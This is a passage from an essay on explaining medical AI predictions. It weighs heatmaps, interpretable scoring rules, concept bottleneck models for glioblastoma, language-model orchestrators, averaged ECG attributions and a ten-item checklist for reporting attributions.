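Their better argument comes from a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's predictions alone, and were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. Most of the trials in the previous section found no such protection against wrong predictions, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the design. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors commit to a judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the AI's advice. That may reduce overreliance,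 but it doesn't correct a heatmap that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants to replace black boxes with models that people can read, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points. Doctors already use hundreds of such scores. A computer can search for a good one by minimising

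$$\frac{\text{training cases misclassified}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}$$

where the size is the number of rules or terms. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. For criminal records from Florida, an algorithm found the best list in under a minute. Its three rules use age, sex and past offences, and they predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

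Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. This argument applies to LIME, which approximates the black box with a simpler model. It is less convincing against Integrated Gradients, whose scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the infection alarm are exact answers to a narrow question. A stronger argument is that an attribution map shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the maps for two competing diagnoses.

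Rudin considers two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban black-box models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and the weaker would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes. These points don't count against either rule, because the ban applies only when accuracy is equal and the weaker rule only requires reporting.

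*No silver bullet* argues that even a readable model can mislead its reader. Suppose a decision tree tests blood pressure first and lactate second. It raises an alarm for everyone with high lactate, and low pressure matters only for older patients whose lactate is normal. For a patient with low pressure and high lactate, the path through the tree includes both conditions, although high lactate alone was enough to raise the alarm. Software can quickly find and remove such redundant conditions, so the problem is a reason to add a computed explanation to the tree rather than to prefer a black box.

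Rudin claims equal accuracy for interpretable models mainly on data with meaningful variables, so it is harder to say how far the argument extends beyond tables. A week of intensive care can be turned into such data if developers and doctors define variables like "latest lactate" and "rise in creatinine over two days". A risk score that adds a point for the rise would show the trend directly, which separate attribution scores for each measurement can't do. Defining these variables takes expert time, and the model may miss patterns that nobody thought to define.

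Transparent rules are harder to write for raw scans. A rule based on the brightness of a single voxel is transparent but useless, because the voxel shows a different part of the brain when the patient's head moves.

### Concepts between the scan and the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that a doctor can name, then makes its diagnosis from those findings alone. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents one for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The model compares two MRI scans of a patient using the criteria doctors use to judge response to treatment.

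A network estimates the tumour's volume on each scan, and also its area, from the two largest perpendicular diameters on one slice. A fixed formula then gives the change:

$$\Delta V=\frac{V_1-V_0}{V_0}\times 100\%$$

A rise of at least 40% in volume or 25% in area counts as progression. The final classifier receives only the measurements, their changes, flags for whether the thresholds were met, the time between scans and a flag for new lesions.

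Suppose the network estimates that a tumour grew from 10 to 15 cm³, a 50% increase that sets the progression flag. If a doctor measures the second tumour at 13 cm³ and corrects the estimate, the increase drops to 30% and the flag is cleared. The classifier can then run again with the corrected values. A heatmap doesn't give a doctor who disagrees with a red patch any comparable value to correct.

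The model's F1 score was 0.48 averaged over four categories of response, and 0.71 for distinguishing progression from everything else. These scores were better than a simpler concept model's and within the range of published black-box models, but they are too low for a clinic to rely on. The design also can't guarantee that the "volume" reflects only the tumour's size. The network could learn to output a slightly larger number whenever the data contain some other sign of progression. A doctor could detect a large discrepancy by measuring the tumour, but probably not a small one.

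The same doubt applies to other concept models. According to *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), existing designs make it hard to verify that a concept is based on the right part of the image. The paper's design ties each concept to a location, with accuracy comparable to that of standard concept models. A radiologist still has to check where the network found its evidence, but the check is easier because each location comes with a named finding.

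Training labels are another obstacle. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes radiologists' labels as expensive and slow to obtain, and *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) adds that they are often noisy because experts disagree. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) avoids the expense by using software that finds ten concepts in radiology reports and checks for negations such as "no fluid", but the software can't find anything the radiologist left out.

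Concept models therefore suit diseases with written criteria, like glioblastoma. They are less useful when a model relies on patterns that doctors don't know. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) mention networks that infer diabetes from an ECG in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, a task for which no cardiologist could list the concepts.

### One explanation for all the data

Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues propose keeping separate explanations for each modality and visit and adding a language model to coordinate them. They call it the explainable AI (XAI) orchestrator and take the idea from tumour boards, where specialists combine their findings to choose a treatment. The orchestrator would receive the patient's data, the prediction and the attribution scores, then write an overall explanation and answer questions. It would give less weight to explanations based on old or noisy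 data. It could advise against a test if the treatment would be the same whatever the result.

Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues sketched a design in which encoders turn images and text into numbers, and a language model combines these with medical literature. They suggest training it on recorded tumour-board discussions, but they did not build a working version. Other researchers have built some of the parts. The intensive-care model that processes vital signs and notes in separate branches scores each modality, and Kamalov's system turns scores into reports and checks some of the claims. But of 15 general explanation libraries that Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues examined at the end of 2023, only one explicitly handled several modalities jointly and only one supported longitudinal data.

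As with the written explanations of intensive-care predictions, the language model could base its explanation on the patient's record instead of the prediction model's scores. One could test for this by giving the language model scores from a different prediction model and checking whether the explanation changes.

They also propose a "delta saliency map" for repeated scans. Its colour would show whether the disease in each area had progressed, and its opacity would show how much the area mattered to the prediction. For a patient whose lung fibrosis worsened over two years, the badly affected areas would appear in strong reds and yellows. The map is easy to read, but it combines two separate facts in one picture. A model that uses only the latest scan could produce the same map as one that compares both. Rerunning the model with the old scan in both positions, and then with the new scan in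 both, would help to distinguish these two kinds of model.

### Averages over many patients

Even Rudin accepts that explanations can help with debugging. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network responded to the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have revealed this. The watermark study described earlier suggests that Rudin is too optimistic about explanations.

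Wagner and colleagues make the best case for using attribution to audit a model or learn about a disease. They averaged attribution maps over groups of patients, using 21,799 ECGs and two kinds of convolutional network. They leave open whether individual maps help doctors.

They first tested four attribution methods on a task with a known answer. Each heartbeat on an ECG has a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex, and a rounder T wave. They trained networks to output the height of one of these waves, so a map for T-wave height should be strongest at the T wave. Only the plain gradient peaked in the right place in all six experiments. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers, tended to highlight the QRS complex even when the network was measuring another wave. Some of this emphasis may be faithful, because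 a network could use the spike to locate the wave it measures. Integrated Gradients probably also highlights the spike because the method multiplies each score by the signal's distance from the baseline, which is largest there.

They then averaged the gradient maps of the 100 ECGs with the highest predictions for each diagnosis:

- **Old heart attacks:** The maps highlighted the beginning of the QRS complex, in the leads where cardiologists look for damage to the front or lower wall of the heart.
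- **Thickened heart muscle:** The maps highlighted the tall R waves that cardiologists measure, but mostly missed the S wave, which a common rule adds to the R wave.
- **Left bundle branch block:** The maps highlighted the right lead. The main criterion is a QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide, and a map can't show whether width mattered.

A different method, TCAV, could test whether the networks used the width of the QRS complex, and both did. TCAV takes ECGs with and without a wide QRS complex and finds the direction in a hidden layer that best separates them. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the prediction.

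A short calculation shows how soon a method's bias, which averaging can't remove, outweighs the noise. If each score has a constant bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over *n* independent maps is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1, this is 1.04 for one map, 0.05 for 100 maps and still 0.04 for 10,000 maps, where almost all of it is bias. The ECG results fit this pattern. The gradient's noise largely disappeared in the averages, while the other methods' preference for the QRS complex was visible in medians over the whole dataset.

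This makes some published results hard to interpret. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and found that 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex. They say this aligns "precisely" with how cardiologists read an ECG. That may be true of their network, because an abnormal QRS complex is a sign of several arrhythmias. But the same two methods also favoured the QRS complex in networks trained to measure something else. The percentage would be better evidence if Fatima and colleagues showed that it falls when the task depends on another wave.

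Averaging also loses information. Wagner and colleagues lined up the heartbeats before averaging, so their maps can't show changes from one beat to the next, such as an irregular rhythm. We also learn little about the doubtful cases from the 100 most confident predictions.

Their most useful result was that the attributions led them to outdated labels in the data. They took ECGs labelled as one kind of front-wall heart attack and grouped them by their attributions, and one group contained a high proportion of women. They reviewed ten of the women's ECGs and concluded that doctors would now consider them normal variants. They could confirm this from the ECGs themselves, without trusting the attribution maps.

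### What each position asks of a developer

| Position | Work for the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on validation | Test the model at each new hospital against confirmed diagnoses | Does not explain errors or identify them in advance |
| Use interpretable models | Define meaningful variables with doctors and search for a small, accurate model | Raw scans |
| Use concept models | Label concepts, and test whether correcting them improves predictions | Cost of labels, and diseases without written criteria |
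| Coordinate explanations | Explain every modality and visit, then check the language model's text against the prediction model | Errors in the scores carry over into the text |
| Keep attribution for audits | Test the method on a known answer, average the maps, and confirm findings by changing the inputs | No help with a single patient |
| Show maps to doctors | Test faithfulness and stability, then run a trial that includes wrong predictions | Little evidence that maps protect against errors |

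The last position requires the most work, although developers often treat a heatmap as easy to add. Technical repairs such as healthy baselines and learned masks don't reduce this work, because each repaired method needs the same tests.

Several of these positions are compatible. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) list what developers should prepare before a clinical study, including a score for each modality, a visible rule for combining modalities, and a fixed procedure for when one is missing. They also ask for calibration, so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. They quote a clinician who "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Late fusion with a few printed weights could provide that equation, at least for the final step of combining the modalities.

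Current practice falls far short of this. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of studies included any explanation, mostly Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method and can't reduce a model's accuracy, so there is little reason to be reassured, as the review is, that explanations did not necessarily reduce accuracy. Another review, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found no study that had comprehensively validated explanations from SHAP, LIME or similar methods with clinicians.

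### What a report of attributions should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions, so that other researchers can reproduce the scores and judge whether they suit the question. They call the checklist a proposal, not an agreed standard.

Imagine a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will need a ventilator within 48 hours, from a chest CT, three days of laboratory values and the admission notes. One patient's risk is 34%, and the average for the reference patients is 12%. Shapley values divide the difference of 22 percentage points into 9 for the scan, 10 for the laboratory values and 3 for the notes. The completed checklist might read:

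| Item | Entry for the imagined model |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Network trained at two hospitals; probability of ventilation within 48 hours; one patient |
| 2. Grouping and display | Modalities first, then lobes of the lung, tests by day, and sentences; signed scores on one colour scale |
| 3. Baseline | 200 pneumonia patients who did not need a ventilator |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | The modality comes from a reference patient, so the network sees one person's scan with another's blood tests |
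| 5. Sampling | All eight sets of modalities; 500 random orders within each modality |
| 6. Guarantees | Scores add up to 22 points, but do not give the effect of removing one modality |
| 7. Random error | Five random seeds; no score moves by more than 0.4 points |
| 8. Randomisation check | Scores stop resembling the originals when the weights are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Removing high-scored parts changes the risk more than removing random parts of equal size; same result after retraining three times |
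| 10. Known failures | Scores for single days can't show a rise in creatinine; mixed patients may be off-manifold |

The sixth entry matters because an input's attribution score may not show how much the prediction would change without that input. Without the notes, this patient's predicted risk might fall from 34% to 26%, a drop of 8 points, although the notes' score is only 3. The two numbers are consistent if the notes affect the prediction mainly in combination with the scan and the laboratory values. A doctor who suspects that the notes belong to someone else needs to know about the 8-point drop.

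The checklist has no separate item for tests the patient never had. Its third and fourth items cover only values that the attribution method hides during the calculation. If nobody measured this patient's lactate, the report should state what the network received in its place and how much of the laboratory score came from that substitute, for example 2 of the 10 points. It could also give the predicted risk for a normal and a high lactate.

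A completed checklist can still contain uninformative entries. In Sarpong and Commey's worked example, a credit model passes the randomisation check "under random weights". The model consists of decision trees, which have thresholds and output values rather than a network's layers of weights, and they do not explain what the check randomised. The checklist also sets no pass marks, so a developer could honestly report a failed test and still show the attribution map to doctors. A hospital would have to decide in advance which results it requires.

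Few doctors would read ten entries during a ward round. For this patient, the screen could show the three scores with a line naming the reference group, a note that nobody measured lactate, and the predicted risk with each modality removed in turn.
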